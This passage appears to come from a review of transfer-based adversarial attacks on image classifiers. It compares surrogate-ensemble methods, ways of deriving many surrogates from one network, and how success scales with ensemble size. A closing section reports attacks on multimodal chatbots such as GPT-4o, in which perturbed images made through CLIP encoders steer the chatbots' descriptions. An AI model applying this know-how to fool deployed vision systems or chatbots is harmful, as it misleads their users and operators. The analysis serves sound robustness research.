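The AdaEA figure for CNNs is the average of its eight results, which doesn't match the 47.6% that Zou and colleagues print. SVRE improves transfer to CNNs but slightly reduces it to transformers, as it did in Tang and colleagues' tests with a mixed set. CWA has the opposite pattern, and the effect is much stronger with I-FGSM as the base. There, CWA gains ten points over equal weights on transformers and loses six on CNNs. Zou and colleagues blame AdaEA's filter for discarding the differences between models along with the conflicts. They argue that SMER, which attacks one model at a time, has the opposite weakness and follows a less accurate direction.

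These results show that some combination methods favour one family at the expense of the other, but not that mixing the families is harmful. Testing that would require comparing the mixed set with single-family sets under the same method.

Yang and colleagues come closer to this in an appendix. They started with an equal-weight average of three CNNs (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11), then added a fourth network, either a CNN or a transformer. They used their Selective Ensemble Attack once the fourth network was added.

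| Fourth network | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding a transformer to the surrogates raised attack success on the transformer targets, DeiT-B and PiT-B, by 12 to 35 points, while adding another CNN raised it by 4 to 8. Success on the two CNN targets also rose slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing the two types has no "opposite effects", the harm that the AdaEA paper had warned of.

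The two set-ups differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement:

- **Budget.** Zou and colleagues allow half as much change per pixel, 8/255 against 16/255, which leaves less room to satisfy both families at once.
- **Room to see a loss.** Three CNNs already fool Yang and colleagues' CNN targets about 95% of the time, so a transformer that diluted the CNNs' influence would hardly show up in the results.
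- **Size.** ResNet-18, ViT-T and DeiT-T are the small versions of their designs, and their perturbations may transfer less well to large targets than those of ResNet-101 or ViT-B.
- **Combination.** Yang and colleagues never report a plain average of the mixed four. Their attack samples surrogates at each step, so the transformer can be absent from some steps, and its gradient then has no chance to cancel the CNNs' gradients there.

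The comparisons also address different questions, so their results are compatible. Zou and colleagues show clearly that a better method can get more out of a mixed set, while Yang and colleagues find no sign that adding a transformer harms a set of CNNs.

### NAMEA and the regions a model ignores

NAMEA (non-attention enhanced meta ensemble attack) is based on the observation that CNNs and transformers respond to different parts of an image. Zou and colleagues locate those parts with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map of the regions behind a network's answer. When they used noise to cover the regions that mattered most to ResNet-18 in 1,000 images, CNN accuracy fell by up to 30%, but transformer accuracy fell by less than 10%.

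They conclude that the regions a CNN ignores are probably the ones a transformer uses, and vice versa. Another explanation is that transformers cope better with missing regions. Covering the regions that matter most to a transformer would help separate the two explanations, but they report this test only for ResNet-18's regions.

The attack uses those ignored regions to get a second kind of gradient from each surrogate. At each outer step, NAMEA makes two copies of the current image and runs 16 inner steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate:

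1. On the first copy, compute the surrogate's ordinary gradient and take a sign step.
2. Find the regions where the surrogate's heat map is above 0.6, and fill them with random noise in the second copy. Compute the same surrogate's gradient there and take a sign step.
3. After the last inner step, merge the two gradients and move the real image.

The merged gradient is

$$g = g_{\text{attended}} + g_{\text{ignored}} \odot \bar M$$

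where $\bar M$ is one in the regions the surrogate ignores and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask stops the gradient from the noisy copy from interfering where the ordinary gradient is most informative. A further adjustment strengthens the gradients in the middle layers of CNNs and weakens the smallest ones in transformers.

Zou and colleagues report that NAMEA outperforms AdaEA by 15.0 points and SMER by 9.6 on average. These figures match only the experiments with MI-FGSM as the base attack. With the corrected AdaEA average, the lead over AdaEA is about 13 points. With I-FGSM, NAMEA leads both methods by about 13 points. With input diversity added to MI-FGSM, it leads AdaEA by 21 points but SMER by only five. In all three cases, it beats the equal-weight average by at least 17 points on both model families.

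NAMEA requires considerable extra computation. Each outer step needs 32 gradients plus the heat maps, compared with 16 gradients for SMER and four for the equal-weight average. Making one image took 0.91 seconds with NAMEA, 0.70 with SMER and 0.03 with equal weights. Zou and colleagues also gave SMER randomly transformed extra copies to check whether NAMEA's advantage came simply from using two images per inner step. NAMEA still did better.

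The ablations support the idea only in part. Results fell by 9.2 points without the gradient from the ignored regions, 7.4 without the ordinary gradient, and 2 without the layer adjustment. Keeping the attended regions or random patches in the second copy worked less well than keeping the ignored regions, but those versions also dropped the mask from the final merge, so they changed more than which regions were hidden. Whether the second copy used a surrogate from the same family as the first or from the other one made almost no difference, which is surprising if the gain comes from pairing what CNNs attend to with what transformers attend to.

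In NAMEA's equations, with I-FGSM as the base, each inner gradient replaces the previous one, so only the two gradients from the sixteenth inner step reach the real image. Both come from the same surrogate, so a single outer step never adds a CNN's gradient to a transformer's. The two families combine only through the copies, which all the surrogates have influenced by that inner step, and over successive outer steps. Part of NAMEA's success may come from this look-ahead on the copies, as it probably does in SVRE, and not from the ignored regions.

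NAMEA may also depend on having plenty of pixels to change. When Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to car camouflage, where the attacker controls only a small texture, it performed badly. They think masking gives up too much of the texture, although they were comparing NAMEA with their own method.

### What one network from the other family adds

Zou and colleagues also varied the proportions of CNNs and transformers, using I-FGSM and a budget of 8/255. The balanced set in the table is the one from their main tests. Each of the other larger sets adds one network to either the three CNNs (ResNet-18, Inception v3 and BiT-101) or the three transformers (ViT-T, DeiT-T and Swin-T).

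| Surrogates | AdaEA on ViTs | NAMEA on ViTs | NAMEA on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three CNNs | 11.3% | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Three CNNs and one ViT | 25.1% | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| Two CNNs and two ViTs | 30.8% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| One CNN and three ViTs | 38.7% | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| Three ViTs | 36.9% | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Adding one transformer to three CNNs more than doubled attack success on transformers with both NAMEA and AdaEA, and raised success on CNNs by 12 points with NAMEA and nine with AdaEA. Adding ResNet-18 to three transformers raised NAMEA's success by 22 points on CNNs and 11 on transformers. The same change raised AdaEA's success by nearly 20 points on CNNs but only two on transformers, and CWA's by less than a point on either, so the benefit of mixing architectures depends partly on the method.

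Some of these gains come from having a fourth surrogate of any kind. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that part is 4 to 8 points on transformers, far less than the gain from adding a transformer. An attacker with several networks from one family should therefore almost always add one from the other family before another of the same kind.

Zou and colleagues infer that perturbations made on transformers transfer better than those made on CNNs. Their results support a weaker claim, that perturbations made on transformers drop less in performance when they move to the other family. With NAMEA, perturbations made on three CNNs did 28 points worse on transformers than on CNNs, while those made on three transformers did only 15 points worse on CNNs than on transformers. The AdaEA paper's tests on CIFAR-10 suggest the same, but Mamede and colleagues found no such asymmetry among deepfake detectors.

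They also report that one CNN with three transformers is the best mixture, but that result depends on a single target, Swin-B. The set with three transformers includes Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin-B, and the balanced set does not. NAMEA fooled Swin-B 56.1% of the time with the three-transformer set and 21.8% with the balanced one. Without Swin-B, both sets average about 50% over the remaining 16 targets. Once a set includes both families, the exact proportions seem to matter much less than whether it includes a close relative of the target.

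## Making several surrogates from one trained network

An attacker may not be able to get a varied set of surrogates, because a specialised dataset may have only one trained network or none. Training several takes a lot of computation, and each one adds a gradient computation to every attack step. Since 2018, several groups have therefore made many surrogates, called variants, from a single network by disturbing its internal values, altering its weights or saving it at different points in its training.

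### Ghost Networks

Li and colleagues (2018) change the network at random while the attack runs. They call the altered versions ghost networks because the attacker never trains or stores them. In networks without skip connections, they apply dropout in every block, which sets a random share $\Lambda$ of the internal values to zero and scales up the rest. In ResNets, they rescale the skip connection, the path that carries a block's input straight to its output:

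$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \text{ random between } 1-\Lambda \text{ and } 1+\Lambda$$

Here $F_l$ stands for the block's own layers. $\Lambda$ was chosen so that accuracy on clean images dropped by about 10%, which gave $\Lambda = 0.22$ for ResNet-50.

The attack uses a different variant at each step, as in the longitudinal ensemble described earlier. This raised success on hidden models by seven percentage points without computing extra gradients. Using a single variant for the whole attack did worse than using the original network (13.9% against 23.7%), so the gain comes from switching between variants. With 100 variants, ten at each step, success reached 44.3% but required ten times as many gradient computations.

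Li and colleagues also found that the variants' predictions differ from each other at least as much as those of separately trained ResNet-50s. This is weaker evidence of useful diversity than it sounds, because randomly damaging a network also makes its predictions vary.

### Extra training at a high learning rate

In *LGV* (2022), Gubri and colleagues alter the weights instead. They train an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) at a constant learning rate, half the initial rate of the original training. This pushes the weights out of the minimum where they had settled. Saving the weights four times per epoch gives 40 sets, and the attack uses one set per step. The extra training is about 8% of the original 130 epochs. The table shows average success on eight hidden CNNs for I-FGSM with 50 steps and a budget of 4/255.

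| Surrogate | Success |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 23.1% |
| Original with random noise on its weights | 31.4% |
| Ghost Networks | 33.6% |
| One network whose weights are the average of the 40 sets | 50.3% |
| All 40 sets, one per step | 70.9% |

The single network in the fourth row accounts for more than half of the gain. Much of LGV's advantage therefore comes from having a better surrogate, not from having many. This network is less accurate on clean images than the original, at 72.2% against 76.1%. The individual sets of weights are generally worse surrogates than the original network, so the improvement appears only when the attacker averages or alternates them.

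### Why changing the weights helps

Gubri and colleagues ran two experiments that help to explain this. Adding random noise to the input gradient at each step never improved transfer, whatever the size of the noise. Adding noise to the weights improved it on all eight targets, by 1 to 21 points, though only within a narrow range of noise levels. For small noise $e$ on the weights $w$,

$$\nabla_x J(x; w+e) \approx \nabla_x J(x; w) + M e$$

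where the matrix $M$ describes how each entry of the input gradient responds to each weight. Noise on the weights therefore disturbs the gradient most at the pixels where it depends on the exact weights.

This probably matters because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive under 90% of the weight settings. Over 50 steps, the attack brightens the pixel about 45 times and darkens it about five times, so the pixel ends at the edge of the budget. If the gradient is positive under only half the settings, the pixel moves in no consistent direction. The perturbation therefore keeps the changes that don't depend on one exact set of weights. Plain noise on the gradient cannot separate these two kinds of pixel, because it is equally strong at every pixel.

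Attacking many weight settings also smooths the loss surface that the attack climbs, because it averages many slightly different surfaces. Averaging mostly removes narrow peaks that exist under only one setting and keeps broad peaks, which are more likely to exist in the target too. Gubri and colleagues measured the curvature of the training loss around each solution and found a maximum of 558 for the original network, 168 for individual LGV weight sets and 30 for their average. Plots of the loss around adversarial images showed the same order.

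Flatness cannot be the whole explanation, because the individual sets are flatter than the original but transfer no better. The directions in which the 40 sets differ also matter. When Gubri and colleagues added half of those differences to a separately trained ResNet-50, transfer was ten points better on average than when they added random noise.

### Sampling from a posterior

A Bayesian treats a network's weights as uncertain. Many settings fit the training data, and the posterior distribution gives the probability of each. If the target shares the surrogate's architecture and training data, its weights are roughly one draw from this distribution, so an image that fools most networks drawn from it should also fool the target.

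The same group had made this argument in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. They sampled networks during one long training run in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, so that the weights visited several minima. Against other ResNet-50s on ImageNet, adversarial examples made on the samples from one run transferred as well as those made on four to six separately trained ResNet-50s, which would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much training.

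Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, introduced the More Bayesian Attack, which starts from a trained network. They assume that the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and they sample new weights from it during the attack. If the loss rose steeply around the trained weights, many samples would classify badly, so they first fine-tune the network for ten epochs to lower its loss at the worst nearby weights. This closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, which was designed for weights and which CWA adapts to images. Each fine-tuning step needs two gradients instead of one. A further refinement, SWAG, estimates the width of the Gaussian from how the weights move during fine-tuning.

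On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255, plain I-FGSM fooled hidden models 43.1% of the time. Sampling weights without fine-tuning raised this to 57.4%, fine-tuning to 79.0%, and SWAG to 83.4%. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255, the full method averaged 91.3% over ten hidden CNNs, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for I-FGSM. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), also samples random changes to the input image.

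### Checkpoints from one training run

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025), Li, He and colleagues save a network repeatedly as it trains and attack the saved versions together. They argue that a network first learns features that any classifier needs for the task and later picks up details specific to its training data and architecture. To find checkpoints from before this later stage, they compute the gap between training and validation accuracy and score each checkpoint in proportion to $e^{-\text{gap}}$.

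The gap seems to be in percentage points, so a checkpoint whose gap is five points wider has a score about 150 times lower. The attacker drops checkpoints with low validation accuracy, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold 98% of the total score, and averages their gradients equally. For a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet, that leaves about 40 checkpoints. Adversarial examples made with them succeeded 61.2% of the time on average against four CNNs and four transformers, compared with 54.3% for checkpoints drawn uniformly at random.

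Accuracy gaps usually start small and widen, so the chosen checkpoints probably come mostly from the early epochs, when the learning rate is high. That would make the method very similar to LGV, which scored 57.2% on the same targets. Unlike LGV, it requires the attacker to train a network from scratch, because downloaded networks usually come with only their final weights. That training may not need much data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on a surrogate trained on 5,000 images fooled targets trained on the other 45,000 images 98.4% of the time.

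### Augmented vision transformers

ViT-EnsembleAttack, by Cao and colleagues, adds variants to a set of separately trained networks. Its surrogates are four vision transformers, and each one gets three random variants:

- The first drops some attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each layer.
- The second multiplies the attention scores by random factors.
- The third mixes the output of each layer's MLP, the small network that follows attention, with a shuffled copy of itself.

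Cao and colleagues tune the strength of each change by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to predict which setting to try next. They score a setting by making adversarial images on the variant and testing them on the other three surrogates, so the tuning never uses the target. The tuning takes about 2,400 seconds and is done only once. The attack then runs every variant twice per step, which requires 24 gradients, compared with four for the equal-weight average.

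With equal weights, the attacks fooled eight targets, mostly CNNs, 48.1% of the time on average across four base attacks. The variants alone raised this to 78.8%, and the full method reached 88.3%, 15.3 points above SMER.

Part of that lead comes from larger steps. Cao and colleagues tripled the usual step size for their full method but not for the baselines. Tripling it without any variants raised the equal-weight average from 48.1% to 65.5%. At the usual step size, their method scored 81.0%, eight points ahead of SMER. They did not test whether adding more trained transformers would help as much as the variants do.

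### Shared blind spots

All variants of a network have the same architecture, and most have learned nearly the same features. If the network relies on a feature that other classifiers ignore, a perturbation that attacks this feature fools every variant, and the attacker cannot tell from the variants that it will not transfer.

The earlier calculation about averaging can be extended to show the cost. Suppose each variant's gradient has length one and consists of three parts at right angles. One part, with squared length $c$, is common to all classifiers. Another, with squared length $b$, is common only to variants of this network, and the rest is unique to each variant. The average over $K$ variants then has squared length

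$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = c + b + \frac{1-c-b}{K}$$

Adding variants shrinks the last term but not $b$. An average of separately trained networks has no $b$ term, so averaging about $1/b$ of them gets as close to a hidden target as averaging an unlimited number of variants. If $b$ is 0.25, that is about four networks.

In the ImageNet experiments of the 2020 paper on Bayesian networks, adversarial examples made with samples from around one minimum also transferred less well than those made with samples from several minima, even when the target had the surrogate's own architecture. On CIFAR-10, however, one of the methods that stay near a single minimum did better than the rest.

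Attacks that use surrogates made from one network transfer much less well to other architectures. Adversarial examples made with the 40 LGV weight sets from a ResNet-50 fooled another ResNet-50 95.4% of the time but Inception v3 only 25.3%. The More Bayesian Attack had an average success rate of 91.3% on CNNs but 29.2% on four vision transformers.

### Variants against separately trained networks

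Three of the studies compare variants of one network directly with several trained networks. All the rows are for ImageNet except the last.

| Study and targets | Variants of one network | Separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2018), nine networks | 30 ghost variants of a ResNet-50: 52.5% | Three ResNet-50s: 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues (2023), seven CNNs | Fine-tuned ResNet-50: 92.2% | Four CNN architectures: 46.6% |
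| Li and colleagues (2025), four CNNs | ResNet-18 checkpoints: 89.1% | Two CNNs and two ViTs: 52.4% |
| Same study, four ViTs | ResNet-18 checkpoints: 33.3% | Two CNNs and two ViTs: 37.6% |
| Same study, four CNNs on CIFAR-10 | 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints: 99.9% | 40 networks, ten from each of four architectures: 98.2% |

The variants do better than separate networks in every row except the one with transformer targets, but some of the comparisons are fairer than others. Both figures in the first row are inflated because the nine targets include one of the attacked networks. The ImageNet checkpoint attack uses about ten times as many gradients as the attack on four separate networks. With only four checkpoints per step, the checkpoints still did better on CNNs, 82.1% to 52.4%, but fell further behind on transformers, 26.8% to 37.6%. Also, half of the separate networks were small transformers,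 which help little against CNNs. In the last row both sets have 40 members, but nearly every attack succeeds, which leaves little room for a difference.

The second row has the widest gap, and most of it seems to come from fine-tuning. Attacks that sampled weights around the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 61.9% of the time on average against VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, not far above the 56.1% for the four architectures. This fits the idea that variants are worth a handful of separate networks. Fine-tuning without SWAG raised the figure to 91.2%. Li and colleagues (2023) did not fine-tune the four architectures, so the row shows that one fine-tuned network can beat four ordinary ones, but not that variants can replace different architectures.

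Adding a second architecture prepared in the same way helps more against some targets than others. Adding a MobileNet to the fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised success on CNNs only from 92.2% to 93.1%. Adding checkpoints of a small vision transformer to the ResNet-18 checkpoints raised success by two points on CNNs and from 33.3% to 61.8% on transformers.

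## How many models to attack and what each extra one adds

Most of the attacks described so far used three to six separately trained surrogates, too few to show whether a tenth or a fiftieth network still helps. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested sets of up to 64 and found that success rises by about the same amount each time the set doubles. Yang and colleagues (2025) used up to 40 and spread them over the steps of the attack, so each step uses only a few.

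### Sets of up to 64 networks

Liu and colleagues took their pool of 64 networks from the public libraries Torchvision and Timm. Fifty-three are CNNs, and the other 11 are transformers or CNN-transformer hybrids. Five families make up nearly half the pool: eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five ViTs.

They drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 surrogates and ran targeted attacks on 100 images, with "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" and "bird" as the target labels. They ran SSA-CWA, the version of the common weakness attack that also alters the image's frequency content, for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual one. They tested the results on seven hidden networks, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts.

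The measured success rates lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of surrogates. Writing $K$ for that number (the original uses $T$), the rule is

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log K + C$$

$C$ is the fitted success rate with a single surrogate, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. $C$ varied with the attack's settings, the target's architecture and the chosen label. Liu and colleagues (2024) report that for a given label, the slope $\alpha$ depends only on the target, and that targets with the same architecture have the same slope. The evidence for the second claim comes from only a few networks.

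### What one more model is worth

Under this rule, doubling the set always adds the same amount, $\alpha \log 2$, whether it grows from one surrogate to two or from 32 to 64. A single extra model adds

$$\alpha \log\frac{K+1}{K} \approx \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

so its value falls in proportion to the number of models already there. If a doubling is worth nine points, the second surrogate adds nine, the fifth adds 2.9, the 21st adds 0.6 and the 64th adds 0.2.

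Each doubling of the number of surrogates takes more extra compute than the last. SSA normally computes 20 gradients per surrogate at each step, or 800 per surrogate over 40 steps. Going from one surrogate to two therefore adds 800 gradients per image, while going from 32 to 64 adds 25,600 for the same gain.

Liu and colleagues fit the target's loss with straight lines against the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling lowers the fitted loss by a fixed amount. This is much slower than the exponential decay they describe. They add convergence theorems for large sets, but say that these are not directly related to the measured curves.

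### How well the line fits

The fits to the success rates have a mean squared error between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the chosen label. The square root of this gives a typical error of five to six percentage points. The fits to the loss, which ranges from about 0 to 10, have a typical error between 0.2 and 0.7.

The measurements show a steady rise, but these errors are too large to show that it is linear. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that goes from 15% to 85% over the same six doublings stays within two points of the best straight line, so seven noisy measurements could not tell them apart, even though the logistic curve levels off below 100% and the line does not.

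Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that results for small sets also vary a lot with which models the attacker draws, which is why they call the rule statistical. A single random surrogate could be AlexNet or a large EfficientNet. The spread shrinks as the sets grow, partly because the pool has only 64 models. Two random sets of 32 share 16 models on average, and there is only one possible set of 64.

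In experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025), the success rate of four-surrogate ensembles ranged from 45.2% to 78.5% depending on which models they contained, with the same eight targets, MI-FGSM and equal-weight averaging throughout. At nine points per doubling, closing that gap by adding models would take nearly four doublings. An attacker with four badly chosen networks would therefore gain about as much from replacing them as from adding 50 more of the same quality.

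### Defended targets and tiny budgets

Attacks on six defences also worked better when they used more of the same 64 surrogates, all trained without adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues report gains of more than 70% on HGD, more than 30% on DiffPure and more than 20% on two adversarially trained networks, although their introduction claims only "over 10%" for defended models. If those gains are in percentage points and compare one surrogate with 64, each doubling adds on average about 12 points on HGD, five on DiffPure and three on the adversarially trained networks.

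They conclude that adding surrogates is enough to break adversarial training, but they tested only two networks trained with early forms of it. One learned from images made with the one-step attack, and the other learned partly from images made on other networks. Neither is a good test of networks trained against strong iterative attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, going from one surrogate to four made little difference against the target trained that way.

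For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw a straight line only after cutting the perturbation budget to 2/255, an eighth of the usual size. With a larger budget, the success rate quickly reached 100% and stayed there. The logarithmic rule therefore seems to describe the middle of a curve, which an experimenter can often find by adjusting the budget.

### Where the line has to bend

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the rule must fail for large enough sets. Yang and colleagues (2025) show how soon that can happen in untargeted attacks. They used MI-FGSM with ten steps, a budget of 16/255 and a pool of 20 surrogates, all CNNs.

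| Target | 4 surrogates | 20 surrogates | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 89.7% | 99.3% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 91.2% | 98.9% | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 85.5% | 13.3 |
| Swin-B | 52.0% | 87.4% | 15.2 |
| Two adversarially trained networks (mean) | 73.7% | 96.2% | 9.7 |
| HGD | 86.4% | 98.9% | 5.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 59.6% | 82.9% | 10.0 |
| Average over all eight | 72.6% | 93.2% | 8.9 |

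The last column divides each gain by 2.3, the number of doublings between four surrogates and 20. If the average kept rising by 8.9 points per doubling, it would reach 100% at about 34 surrogates and an impossible 102% at 40. The targets that gained least per doubling were the ones the attack already fooled most of the time.

Odds, the number of successes per failure, give a more sensible way to extrapolate. On average they rose from 2.6 to 13.7, or 5.2-fold, with five times as many surrogates. If the odds stay proportional to the number of surrogates, the average success rate with 40 surrogates would be about 96.5%. Each further doubling would then roughly halve the remaining failures, a large improvement for the attacker, though the curve would look flat on a plot of success rates. Two points cannot establish such a rule, but unlike the logarithmic one, it cannot predict a success rate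 above 100%.

Yang and colleagues did see the curve flatten. In the equal-weight average, every increase up to 20 surrogates helped, but with diminishing gains.

How much extra models help also depends on the base attack. Going from four surrogates to 20 raised the success rate by 20.6 points with MI-FGSM, 15.5 with TIM and 10.3 with DIM. The gain was only 4.7 points with PGN, a slower attack that samples nearby images to find flat regions, because PGN already succeeded 92.9% of the time with four surrogates.

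### A fresh random subset at each step

The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) separates two numbers that are the same in an ordinary ensemble attack. One is how many models the attack uses at each step, which sets the cost. The other is how many it uses altogether. Given a pool of $s$ surrogates, each step does the following:

1. Draw $m$ surrogates at random from the pool.
2. Run the current image through them and average their logits with equal weights.
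3. Compute the gradient of the loss, add it to MI-FGSM's running total and take the usual sign step.

The running total then contains gradients from many more models than any one step uses. Li and colleagues did something similar with ghost networks in 2018, but Yang and colleagues (2025) use separately trained models, and several per step.

Attacking four of 20 models per step, SEA succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for attacking a fixed four and 93.2% for attacking all 20 at every step. SEA therefore gets about three quarters of the benefit of the extra 16 models with no more gradient computations than the fixed four. Averaged over eight base attacks, the success rates were 90.9% for SEA, 82.4% for the fixed four and 95.2% for all 20.

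Attacking half as many models per step lowers the success rate only slightly, if at all. In a pool of four older networks, drawing two per step succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% for using all four. With a pool of 20 models, drawing two per step beat using a fixed four for seven of the eight base attacks and fell 0.6 points short for the other, DIM.

SEA also helped in a targeted test against four adversarially trained networks. Drawing three of four surrogates at each step produced the chosen label 33.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% with only three surrogates throughout. Against two chatbots, Qwen and ChatGLM, SEA changed the one-word label on 52 and 50 of 100 images, compared with 40 and 39 for a fixed set of four surrogates. The chatbot test was lenient because any word different from the original answer counted as a success.

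### How many models ten steps can cover

A random draw repeats some models and misses others. The chance of missing a given model at one step is $(s-m)/s$, so after $T$ steps the expected number of different models used is

$$s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s-m}{s}\Big)^{T}\right)$$

With four models per step and ten steps, the formula gives:

| Models in the pool | Expected number used |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
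| 20 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 26.1 |

When Yang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the pool from four models to 40 and kept drawing four per step, success rose quickly up to 20 models and slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to saturation of the ensemble. A second possible cause is that, by the formula, doubling the pool from 20 to 40 increases the number of different models the attack uses by less than half, from about 18 to 26. Ten steps of four draws can use at most 40 different models, so the phrase "as many surrogates as you want" in the paper's title is true only up to that limit.

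Drawing models without replacement avoids this waste. In the earlier test, which used two of 20 models per step, independent draws used only 13 different models on average. Drawing without replacement beat them by two points with MI-FGSM and 1.2 points with TIM. A method that learns each model's selection probability during the attack did slightly worse than either kind of random draw. An attacker using SEA can therefore shuffle the pool and work through it.

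SEA also beat SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the common weakness attack, but those methods had four surrogates and SEA had 20. Most of its lead probably comes from the larger pool.

### What an extra model costs

Yang and colleagues (2025) took 3.1 minutes to attack 1,000 images for ten steps with two models per step, 4.6 with three and 5.4 with four. Each extra model therefore added about 1.2 minutes on average, or 0.07 seconds per image. Peak memory was 11.2, 13.3 and 18.4 GB, respectively. They estimate that attacking 20 models at every step would take five times as much time and memory as attacking four. Loss fusion would avoid the extra memory.

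Architecture affects running time and memory use as much as the number of models does. Four ResNets took 1.8 minutes and 7.3 GB, and four dual path networks took 6.4 minutes and 21.9 GB. Adversarial examples from the two sets transferred almost equally well, at 73.3% and 73.0%.

Adding surrogates seems to be a more efficient use of computation than the alternatives. PGN with four surrogates reached 92.9% in 194 minutes. MI-FGSM with 20 surrogates reached 93.2% and should take about 27 minutes, assuming it needs five times as much computation as with four. Drawing four of the 20 surrogates at each step reached 88.4% in 5.9 minutes.

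SEA needs all the models to be available, either in memory or on disk. Keeping 20 of them loaded fills about a fifth of the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. Loading them from disk when needed takes an average of 3.7 seconds each, which adds 133 seconds for four new models at each of nine later steps. This total assumes that the attacker runs every image through one step before loading the next models. An attacker who finishes one batch of images at a time would have to repeat the loading for each batch.

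### Image encoders against chatbots

Attacks on chatbots that accept images mostly use CLIP image encoders as surrogates. These are trained together with a text encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. There are fewer good CLIP encoders than good ImageNet classifiers, so these ensembles are smaller.

Liu and colleagues (2024) used 12 surrogates and moved each altered image towards a target image in all of them at once. They report that success against chatbots still rises with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, as it did in an earlier test that used the 64 classifiers as surrogates. In that earlier test, success rates against the three chatbots were similarly low with one surrogate, but they rose at very different rates as surrogates were added.

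With all 12 encoders and a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the target object in 99% of its descriptions when the target was a cat and 52% when it was a car. The average over nine chatbots and five objects was 82%, which fell to 43% with a budget of 8/255. These rates include descriptions that also mention noise or poor image quality. Excluding those descriptions lowered the success rates by about ten percentage points at the smaller budget.

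More recent work gets similar results from far fewer encoders. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced O-Attack, which compares the altered image with a target picture and its caption using several of each encoder's late layers instead of only the last. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders and penalises perturbations that work much better on some encoders than on others. The table shows its average success against six commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

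| CLIP encoders | Success |
|---|---|
| One | 60.0% |
| Two (two different pairs) | 70.3% and 74.9% |
| Three | 81.4% |
| Four | 82.2% |

The fourth encoder added only 0.8 points, whereas a logarithmic curve fitted to the results for one and three encoders would have predicted 5.6. The gain may have been small because the fourth encoder has the same architecture as one of the first three, a ViT-B/32, although it was trained on different data.

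How the attack uses an encoder mattered more than the number of encoders. O-Attack with one encoder did better than an earlier method, FOA-Attack, with three (46.2% success). Nie and colleagues also increased the number of randomly cropped views of the image per step from three to ten, which raised success from 71.7% to 81.4% and the time per image from about 86 seconds to 245. The longer time is roughly 700 times what SEA takes per image when attacking classifiers.

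### Similar models or a limited budget

Each extra model may add less because the success rate is already close to 100%, the new models resemble the old ones, or the perturbation budget is too small to fool any more models.

The first explains much of the flattening in untargeted attacks. It accounts for the small gains on the easiest targets in the experiments of Yang and colleagues (2025). It also accounts for the straight line that reappeared when Liu and colleagues reduced how much the attack could change the image. With the same pool of surrogates, the restricted attack kept gaining from extra models well after the usual attack had stopped improving.

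Some evidence also supports the second. Yang and colleagues attacked three and then four surrogates from the same family, and did the same with a mixed set. If the odds of success grow in proportion to the number of surrogates, the fourth model should multiply the odds by 1.33.

| Surrogates | Three | Four | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual path networks | 69.4% | 73.0% | 1.19 |
| VGGs | 61.2% | 65.6% | 1.21 |
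| DenseNets | 72.8% | 76.5% | 1.22 |
| ResNets | 68.1% | 73.3% | 1.29 |
| One from each family | 73.2% | 78.5% | 1.34 |

The mixed set gained what the proportional rule predicts, and all four single-family sets gained less. The mixed set also gained most with TIM as the base attack. The differences in success rate are only about one percentage point, so adding a fourth model from the same family still gave most of the gain of adding one from a different family. The effect could be much stronger in larger sets, where a family's shared weaknesses make up more of the average.

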